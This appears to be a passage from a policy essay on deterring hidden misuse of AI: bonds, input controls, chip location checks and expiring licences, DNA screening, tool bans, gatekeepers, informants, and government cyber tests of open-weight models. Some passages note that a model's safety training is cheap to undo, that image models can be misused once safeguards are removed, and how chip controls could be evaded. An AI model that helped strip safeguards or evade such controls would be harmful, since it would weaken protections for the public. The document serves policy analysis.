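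A state could take money in advance without collecting the full cost of a disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a yearly fee based on their risk, and that the government cover the harm. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk under a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The government would spend the fees on safety research. Unlike a deposit, the fee would not be refunded, so developers could reduce what they pay only by persuading the experts that their models had become safer.

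### Who could post a bond for AI

The state can demand a bond only from someone who needs its permission or has something the state can take away. Reti and Weil suggest requiring the leading developers to hold catastrophe cover as a condition of a licence. A state could ask the same of companies that host powerful models. The developer of a closed model could also get its money back, since it can shut the model down and wait until any harm would have appeared.

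The developer of an open-weight model can never reach that point, because copies remain in use, so the state would have to choose an arbitrary end date. If the state held 100 million dollars for five years, the length of liability in the model bill, the developer would lose 15 million dollars at a net cost of 3% a year. That would stop the release in the earlier example, which was worth 5 million dollars to its developer and 100 million to users, even though the release was good for society overall. Many foreign developers would pay nothing, unless they wanted to sell something else in the country.

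Deposit schemes cannot reach people who run models at home. A download site could charge a deposit, but users could get the same file elsewhere. Returning the file could not earn a refund, because the user, unlike someone who returns a drum of solvent, could keep a copy. Users also cannot prove that they never misused the model unless they let someone inspect everything they did with it. A website or trading partner can still demand a stake from an unknown agent before dealing with it, but this protects only those that demand one.

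## Limiting what the hidden act needs

Nobody can collect a deposit on a file that people copy for free, but many hidden acts also need something that people have to buy. An input control is a limit, charge or check on such an input. It can deter even people who are sure they won't be caught, because they will give up an act if the control makes it cost more than it is worth to them.

### Five conditions

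An input control is likely to work if

- nobody can carry out the act without the input,
- few suppliers sell it,
- no substitute is easy to get,
- people can't make it at home, and
- suppliers or officials can check buyers without stopping lawful use.

Whether a check is worth its cost often depends on the substitutes available. Suppose 100,000 people a year buy a chemical, and 20 of them each use it to make something that does 50,000 dollars of harm. A check that takes five dollars' worth of each buyer's time costs 500,000 dollars a year. If it stopped all 20, it would prevent 1,000,000 dollars of harm. If 12 of them found another source, it would prevent only 400,000, and the public would be better off without the check.

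### Methamphetamine in 1995

In the 1990s, American producers made most of their methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold and asthma medicines. In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that had supplied producers with more than half of these chemicals. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects of the shutdown, mostly using California records.

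| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Return to about the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Within 18 months |
| Admissions to drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. The evidence that the shutdown caused the changes is good, because nothing else is likely to have cut the drug's purity so far and so fast. The effect faded because the shutdown removed only two sellers, and the chemicals were still on sale elsewhere.

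Many states later restricted the sale of cold medicines in shops. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that did so at different times. It found that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that a law making the medicines prescription-only had no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and thought production might move out of state. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that similar rules in the Czech Republic, where small producers had supplied the market, were followed by more organised crime and no clear gain in public health.

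The shop restrictions closed small kitchens that larger producers could easily replace, while the 1995 shutdown hit suppliers that the large producers depended on. Even the shutdown's gain was temporary, but a temporary gain can still be worth having if somebody uses the time, for example to treat more addicts while the drug is scarce.

### A charge on blank tapes

Tape recorders let people copy music at home, where neither musicians nor the state could see them. In the early 1960s GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers in Germany, wanted manufacturers to have shops pass on the names of recorder buyers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this in 1964 because enforcing copyright that way would have intruded on people's homes. The legislature then allowed private copying and, from 1965, made manufacturers pay a levy on each recorder. It extended the levy to blank tapes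 in 1985.

A levy on blank tapes can be collected without knowing what anyone records, so it also falls on people who copy nothing. Suppose 60% of blank tapes end up with copied music on them, and each of those costs musicians $2 in lost sales. A levy of $1.20 on every tape would then raise as much as musicians lose. A pianist who tapes her own practice would pay $1.20 though she does no harm, while someone who copies an album would pay 80 cents less than the copy costs musicians. Offices that used tapes for dictation also overpaid.

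Refunds would correct this if buyers could prove what they had done with their tapes, as a workshop can prove that it returned a drum of solvent. But a pianist can't prove that she never copied an album. In *Padawan v SGAE* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that states may not charge the levy on equipment that a business clearly buys for purposes other than private copying, but may charge private buyers without asking whether they copy anything.

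The levy compensates musicians but barely discourages copying, because someone who already owns a tape can reuse it at no extra charge. People can also switch to equipment or media that the levy does not cover. In 1992 the United States put a charge on digital recorders and blank digital media. In 1999 an appeals court held that the law did not cover a portable music player that took its files from a computer. People were soon copying far more music with computers than they had with digital tape.

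A levy on graphics cards to pay for the harm from AI misuse would have the same faults. Gamers and film editors would pay most of it, and a criminal would pay it only once per card, however often he misused the card.

### What a hidden AI user has to buy

Someone who misuses a model at home needs its weights, a processor, electricity and whatever else the particular harm requires. Weights are a poor target for restriction once a developer has released them. The other inputs vary greatly with what the user wants to do.

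| Input, and the act that needs it | Few suppliers? | Substitutes | Can buyers make it? | Checks that spare lawful users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips, for training a large model | Yes | Weaker chips, in larger numbers | No | Yes, since large buyers are few |
| A graphics card, for running a small model | Few makers, but millions of owners | Many other recent computers | No | No |
| Made-to-order DNA, for building a virus | Dozens of main companies | Some natural sources | Increasingly, with a desktop machine | Yes |

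A handful of companies design the most powerful AI chips, and nearly all of them depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Chip production is therefore a chokepoint, a stage that most of the activity must pass through and that few parties control. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022, but smuggling is common. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

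The seller often has no duty to know where its chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the buyer meant to divert the chips. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers, but smugglers can fool them. A 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro alleges that smugglers had already sent the real machines to China when inspectors arrived, that the inspectors saw dummies with copied labels, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

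### Finding out where a chip is

A chip can give evidence of its location through the time it takes to answer a message. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which shows that this particular chip is answering, and the server records when the reply arrives. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

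distance ≤ ½ × reply time × signal speed

In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Malaysia. If it answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 6 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of that server, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer.

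*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, while a slow one does not show that it is far away. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, but it is still a reason to send an inspector.

The check reveals little about the chip's owner and does not show what the chip is computing. In the same work, the method could locate one kind of chip to within 79 kilometres where landmark servers were dense, and another only to within 298 kilometres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which the chip measures its own distance and reports only that it is in an allowed area.

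The system depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip, because someone who extracted it could put a copy near the landmark server and use the chip elsewhere. The system also gives little information before anyone installs the chip, which is a serious gap because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. If a chip never reports from its destination, the authorities learn that it is missing, but by then the smugglers have had time to move it.

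The cost seems modest. Transformer cites estimates that 100 to 500 new servers would be enough, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Chips that stop without permission

Location checks let the authorities learn that a chip has gone missing, but the thief can go on using it. An offline licence would stop the chip from working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a design for such a licence that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

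A regulator issues a licence, a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the file names it, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. It then runs until it has used up the allowance, and stops computing until it gets a new licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

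The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can email the regulator a list of chips and carry the licences to them on a memory stick. The licence is therefore one of the few tools that could work on a machine with no link to the outside world, and the regulator can stop the machine by not renewing the licence.

An owner might try to install old firmware that doesn't require a licence, use one licence many times, or stockpile licences. Petrie proposes a defence against each, but these defences depend on memory inside the chip that the owner cannot rewrite. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If a chip has 100 spare bits, uses one for each licence and has to last five years, each licence must cover about 18 days. In an emergency, regulators might then have to wait up to 18 days for the current licence to run out, or longer if the owner had saved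 some licences.

Petrie reads Nvidia's public documents as showing that the H100 already has the necessary protections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses more doubt about the H100's defence against old firmware, and says that a secure system might need new chips. Physical attacks are harder to rule out in either case. Petrie hopes they would be too delicate and expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, which is reasonable for a data centre but helps little if one chip is enough.

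Nvidia tried restricting home hardware in 2021, with poor results. It limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one of them. By 2022 miners had software that bypassed the limit entirely.

The most serious security objection is that someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences to anyone, and a government that held it could shut down computers in other countries, including those in hospitals. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. Foreign customers might still prefer chips that no American official can switch off. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer notes that location checks need no such switch, but Nvidia fears that they would also reduce customers' trust in it. If buyers moved to Chinese suppliers such as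 Huawei, the United States would lose the sales as well as the information.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

As of 9 December 2026, the United States had no law requiring exported AI chips to report their location, though Congress was close to passing one. Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ partly because the bill has changed. Its cosponsor Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* kept the tracking but did not mandate a kill switch, and it excluded consumer hardware.

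The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. That version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gave the Department of Commerce a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. It let the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic site visits and location checks. Rehman objects that inspections must be random because an owner who expects a visit can prepare for it, and the Super Micro case supports her.

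Industry and lawmakers also disagree about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

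On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip-tracking requirements. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) listed the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control bills in the package and expected Congress to pass the package within days. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the package would also make the Department of Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

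### What chip controls can reach

Chip controls could restrict the training of large models. An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Few buyers could assemble that many chips, and they would have to run them for weeks, long enough for a location check or an expiring licence to take effect.

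Large-scale hosting needs many chips too. A criminal can run a few agents on one computer, but running tens of thousands at once takes a data centre or a large cloud account. Location checks do not help with the cloud account, because a customer in China can rent a chip that sits in Malaysia, where its licence requires it to be. This is why the remote-access licence in the defence bill matters.

Controls on chips do not reach someone who runs a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card. A location check would confirm that the card is in its owner's house, where it is allowed to be. An offline licence that counts clock cycles would count them the same way for a video game and a cyberattack. Millions of lawful owners would have to keep applying for licences, and people who already own cards could refuse the update that adds the requirement. Undoing a model's safety training takes so little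 computation that no limit on chips would prevent it.

Chip controls might still affect home users indirectly by slowing the developers whose models they download, but the evidence for this is weak. After four years of American restrictions, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Chinese and trailed the closed models by only 93 days. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, and smuggled or rented chips may have helped narrow it. Still, a legislator who wants to limit what people can run at home should not rely on export controls.

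### Checking orders for DNA

Some harms require an input besides computing power. A model on a home computer might help someone design a dangerous virus, but the design hurts nobody until somebody builds the virus, and most people would have to order the DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks work just as well if nobody knows that the customer used AI.

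Made-to-order DNA meets the conditions better than a graphics card does. The company has to read the sequence anyway to make the DNA, and most customers are laboratories with an address and a reputation. Made-to-order DNA meets the fourth condition least well, because desktop machines let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA itself. Screening rules would have to cover sales of those machines too.

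Voluntary screening has had gaps. In a 2023 test, MIT researchers sent 38 companies disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A company that screens carefully also bears costs that a careless competitor avoids, which is the usual argument for legally requiring screening.

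At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law requiring every DNA seller to screen. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told scientists with federal grants to buy from companies that did. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Early in 2026, senators from both parties introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Department of Commerce require screening. The European Commission had proposed a general requirement in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states had to adopt it before it became binding.

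DNA screening doesn't prevent fraud or the hacking of a hospital's computers, because neither needs physical supplies. For a drone attack, the equivalent input would be the drone or its parts.

### Banning the tool itself

A legislature can also ban a tool that has almost no lawful use. The European Union did this by amending its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even to tools given away as open source, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones.

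The ban mainly affects suppliers. The AI Act does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to cover someone who runs such a tool alone at home. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize sharing fake intimate images without the person's consent in ways likely to cause serious harm. Private use, unlike sharing, may leave no victim or trace.

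Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Possessing the images was already a crime, but images are easy to delete. If a man makes such images on ten days a year and wipes them beyond recovery the same evening, a search on a random day would find images about 3% of the time, but it would find the tool whenever he had kept it.

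The police still need a reason to search his computer, so the offence makes a search more productive but not more likely. It probably has more effect on people who sell or share such tools, since they have to advertise to strangers.

Both laws depend on telling the forbidden tool from a lawful one. This is easier when a seller advertises the tool's purpose, or when somebody has trained it on illegal images. But a general image model can also produce abusive pictures if its user removes the safeguards, and a small add-on file may be enough to adapt it. A ban on every model that someone could misuse would cover ordinary design software. The same problem rules out a ban on models that can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers, because the hospital's staff need them to find the weaknesses before attackers do.

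## Relying on reputation, gatekeepers and informants

Besides tools, many criminals need customers, a company to process their payments, or a partner who knows what they are doing. Customers can stop buying, companies can refuse service, and partners can go to the police. A legislator can try to strengthen these reactions instead of watching the conduct itself.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose a dealer earns 1,000 dollars a year from a regular customer and could make some extra money by selling him diluted solvent. If the customer finds out, he takes his business elsewhere for good. Cheating once does not pay if

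gain from cheating ≤ *q* × *d* × *r* / (1 − *d*)

Here *r* is the profit per period, *q* is the chance that customers find out, and *d* is the weight the dealer puts on the next period. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to him today, perhaps because he is impatient or might be out of business by then. Losing a customer who brings in 1,000 dollars of profit a year therefore costs him 900 dollars for next year, 810 for the year after, and so on, for a total of 9,000. If the customer always finds out, the dealer stays honest unless cheating gains him more than 9,000 dollars. If the customer finds out one time in ten, the limit is 900 dollars. The same limit applies to the yearly gain if the dealer plans to keep cheating until the customer notices.

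The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler pointed out in 1981 that honest trade has to be profitable, since a dealer who makes no profit from a customer loses nothing when the customer leaves. Customers therefore pay higher prices for honesty, and fierce price competition can undermine it.

Lost business deters misconduct as a fine does, without an official having to impose it, and it also deters less when the conduct is harder to see. It has no effect on a dealer who is about to retire, because *d* is then zero. It also works only if customers care about the conduct. A workshop that pours solvent down the drain may still do good work for its customers, and the people whose well it pollutes are not among them.

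### Diamond dealers who avoid the courts

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described how New York's diamond dealers enforced their agreements almost entirely among themselves. A handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" made a deal binding, and sellers often gave buyers 30 or 60 days to pay. Suing a buyer who failed to pay could take up to three years, and courts seldom compensated the seller for business lost in the meantime.

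New York's Diamond Dealers Club required its 2,000 members to take their disputes to its own arbitrators. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 reached a judgment. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, it posted his picture in the club and told the world's other diamond exchanges, where he probably also traded. In the formula, this raised *q* to nearly one and put all his future profit at risk. Bernstein calls that profit a reputation bond, which, unlike a cash bond, ties up no money.

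The diamond dealers did not rely on reputation to prevent misconduct that others could rarely detect. For example, a broker might receive an offer of 500 dollars a carat, tell the seller it was 400, and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer sealed the stone in an envelope, wrote the terms on the outside and signed across the seal. The arbitrators preferred suspending members to expelling them, because an expelled dealer had little left to lose and might sue the club.

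Few trades could copy these arrangements. New members needed two years in the industry, and the club posted their pictures for ten days so that others could object, which made it hard for a cheat to return under another name. Rabbinical courts could also exclude Orthodox dealers from their religious community. The state still supported the system, since New York's courts held members to their promise to arbitrate and could enforce the awards. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how the trade has since come under strain, as low-wage workers in India displaced Western merchants and the diamond company De Beers began selling directly to consumers.

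### Drug sellers with ratings

Reputation can also work among anonymous people who cannot go to court. Silk Road, which ran from February 2011 to October 2013, was a website where anonymous sellers sold illegal drugs by mail to anonymous buyers. According to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that sellers with better ratings on such a market charged more and sold faster than those with poor ratings or none. A good record therefore raised a seller's future profit, *r*, and so gave him more to lose by cheating. The study did not assign ratings at random, so part of the difference may reflect better drugs or service.

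Zajacz (2017) is less impressed by the order on Silk Road, arguing that the anonymity that protected the site also made its rules hard to enforce, and that its shared norms were too weak to compensate. The people running such a market can cheat too. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest, vanished with their customers' money, reportedly about $12 million. They had decided to stop trading, so they no longer needed a good reputation.

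Ratings protect buyers but not the public. On Silk Road, they helped an illegal trade run more smoothly, and a perfect record meant that a seller had reliably completed illegal sales.

### Starting again under a new name

A bad reputation does little harm to someone who can drop it. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) works out how much this matters when a new name is free.

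In each round of their model, people meet in random pairs, and each person decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the past conduct of any name. Nearly everyone cooperates if people cannot change their names, because anyone who cheats can expect others to cheat him in the next round, but if name changes are possible, a cheat comes back as a newcomer.

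The remedy is to treat newcomers badly. On the auction site eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. Starting again then costs something, so people have a reason to keep the name they have. But honest newcomers pay as well. Friedman and Resnick proved that, if people occasionally make mistakes and the group is large, no arrangement does noticeably better than this one, which gives each person an average of

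1 − *α* / (2 − *α*)

where *α* is the share of people who leave and are replaced each round, and 1 would mean that everyone always cooperated. If a tenth leave each round, the group loses about 5% of what it could have gained.

An entry fee avoids the bad treatment but, like a bond, keeps out honest poor people if it is high enough to deter rich cheats. Friedman and Resnick therefore suggest that a trusted service give each person a single name for each setting, such as a group of support forums. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The service checks who is asking and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a name inside that the service never sees. People can then stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name in that setting.

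Reputation is a weak restraint on anonymous users of AI models because they can easily take new names. Suppose newcomers to a marketplace have to accept terms that cost them 200 dollars before others trust them. If customers expose a seller who used a model to defraud them, he can start again under a new name and lose only about 200 dollars, instead of the 9,000 he would lose if he had to keep his old one.

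The problem is worse for software, because an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent under a thousand names. A service that allows each person one name cannot count copies the way it counts people. An operator can also build up a good record and then replace the model behind it with a worse one. An identifier for an agent therefore helps only if it can be traced to a person or firm with something to lose.

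### Making gatekeepers liable

If customers cannot see misconduct or do not mind it, the state can penalise companies that provide a service the wrongdoer needs. For example, accountants and lawyers can be liable for frauds that they could have stopped by refusing to work for a client. In his 1986 article on gatekeepers, Kraakman set out conditions under which this is worth doing:

- the misconduct is serious, and realistic penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves,
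- gatekeepers would not do enough to stop it without a legal duty,
- they can stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for a more willing provider, and
- the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, adds that gatekeeper liability has to deter wrongdoing more cheaply than penalising the wrongdoers alone, which is difficult to establish. Gatekeepers depend on the clients they are meant to police, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. When several work on the same transaction, each may lack information that the others have. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* notes that the skills gatekeepers use to detect wrongdoing can also help them evade oversight, and proposes that governments enlist other private parties to watch them.

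Gatekeepers may also refuse too many people. Suppose a payment company earns $20,000 a year from a website that sells $1 million of mostly lawful goods. If the company expects to pay $30,000 a year for harm the site's users cause, it will drop the site, and the lawful sellers will lose their business.

A milder rule requires gatekeepers to report suspicious clients, as banks must report suspected money laundering. Legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed extending this to other gatekeepers and protecting those who report from later liability. Tuch supports the idea but warns that the protection is hard to design, because broad protection lets a gatekeeper file a report and stop checking, while narrow protection makes reporting one more burden on top of existing duties.

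### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies put pressure on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, in 2025, and the results show how much a gatekeeper can do about AI models that people run at home. The site had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Many of its files are adapters, small add-ons that teach a model a new style or a particular face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, imitated real people.

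The site's own rules had not kept out abusive requests. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests that users had offered to pay for through the site between October 2023 and January 2025. They found 323 that asked for images or models of real people, including some for explicit images, which the site already prohibited.

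In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped its users from earning money from the likeness of real people (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor still dropped the site, and card payments stopped on 23 May. That month Civitai also banned all models made to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai attributed this ban partly to payment companies and partly to new laws in the United States and Europe.

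Civitai began taking cryptocurrency, and much of the activity moved to other sites. Users organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found a website dedicated to archiving Civitai's files out of reach of its moderators. Other users went to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which then restricted images of celebrities under similar pressure from payment companies.

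The 5,000 models are about 15% of the number the earlier survey counted, so the ban probably made most of the models in that survey harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. Payment companies are also few enough to follow a business from one site to the next. But a volunteer who gives files away does not need a payment company, and someone who already has a file can make images at home without anyone's help. The pressure therefore works best against people who sell models or images.

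### What happened when a site closed

On 5 May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a large website for fake pornography of real people, shut down after losing a critical service provider. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a crime. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much fake pornography people posted on three other sites after these events. It used activity in each site's other sections to estimate how much they would have posted if neither event had occurred.

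One site had 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more people a week who were new or returning after at least two months. On another, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by 103 a week. A board for sexual requests on the forum 4chan received 3,294 more posts, and 86% of a sample of its opening posts asked for fake images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved rather than shrank.

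That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or some 130 a week, so users who moved from it could hardly account for a rise of 737 a week on one site. Activity on that site also began to climb in March, before the closure. Better AI tools may have increased demand at the same time, and nobody knows how much more demand would have grown if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Still, there is no sign in the results that losing a service provider, together with a new law, reduced the total.

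Gatekeepers can also burden lawful businesses. Payment companies pressed the games shop Itch.io over sexual content too, and 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reports the complaint that this harms lawful art. If the state asked for such a ban, the site's owners could challenge it in court, but a private company's decision to stop serving them is much harder to challenge.

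### Encouraging people to report themselves

The person who knows most about a hidden act is usually the one who did it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that the state can get offenders to come forward without weakening deterrence much. It can do this by offering anyone who confesses a penalty slightly below what he would pay on average if he kept quiet.

In the earlier example, an offender faced a 5% chance of a $50,000 fine, an expected cost of $2,500. If the state lets him confess and pay $2,400, he saves $100 on average and avoids the risk of the full fine. Someone considering the act still expects to pay almost as much as before. The state no longer has to investigate those who confess, and it may learn about the harm early enough to limit it, for example by closing a contaminated well.

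The offer works only if the offender thinks someone might catch him. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected fine is 50 dollars, and the state would have to charge him less than that for confessing.

Confessing can also invite lawsuits. In the chemical tank example, a firm that hides a leak has a 25% chance of losing a lawsuit over 1,000,000 dollars of harm, so hiding it costs 250,000 dollars on average. If the firm reports the leak, its neighbours will almost certainly win the full 1,000,000, so it keeps quiet. If courts quadrupled damages only for firms that hid their leaks, hiding and reporting would both cost 1,000,000 dollars on average, and a small discount would make reporting cheaper. But the firm with 600,000 dollars would still keep quiet, because hiding the leak would cost it 150,000 dollars on average and reporting it would cost all 600,000.

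Companies face a similar problem when they look for wrongdoing by their own employees. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that a firm that is always liable for its employees may avoid investigating them, because victims and prosecutors could use its findings against it. For example, a company that runs AI agents on its own computers can choose whether to keep logs, which would help it stop misuse but would also be evidence against it. As remedies, Kraakman discusses shielding the results of internal audits, lowering penalties to offset the extra risk that monitoring creates, or penalising firms that fail to monitor while still making them pay for some of the harm.

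### Rewarding and protecting informants

The more people know about an act, the harder it is to hide. Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 18% if 10 people know and 87% if 100 know.

The state can raise these chances by setting members of a group against each other. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing immunity to the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel that nobody was yet investigating. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, according to the department. Each member knows that another could confess first, so waiting is risky. The state can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1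 million. Paying only when a case succeeds gives people less reason to invent accusations, though informants may have to wait years for the money after losing their jobs.

AI laws so far protect informants more than they reward them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so other engineers who notice a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The largest developers must also let the covered staff report concerns anonymously within the company, but the Act does not give informants a share of any penalty.

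The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission runs an online channel for anonymous reports about AI companies. Whistleblower laws suit large companies, where many people see each other's work. An employee can reveal, for example, that a developer skipped its safety tests before releasing a model's weights.

A person who runs the released model alone at home has no colleagues to report him and no accomplice who might confess first. He may still give himself away by boasting in a chat group, sharing what he made, or leaving his screen on when someone else is in the room. If someone who notices tips off the police, they can use the tip to justify a search. If he avoids these mistakes, nobody will know what he is doing until the harm appears.

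## Constraining the use of open-weight models

What a person can do alone with a downloaded model depends on how capable the model is and whether its safeguards hold. In 2026, government testers in Britain and the United States measured both for hacking, which they could test safely by running whole attacks on simulated networks.

### What the testers found

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. A person with some technical background could solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest usually take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

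GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the second test, each model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders who respond to an attack.

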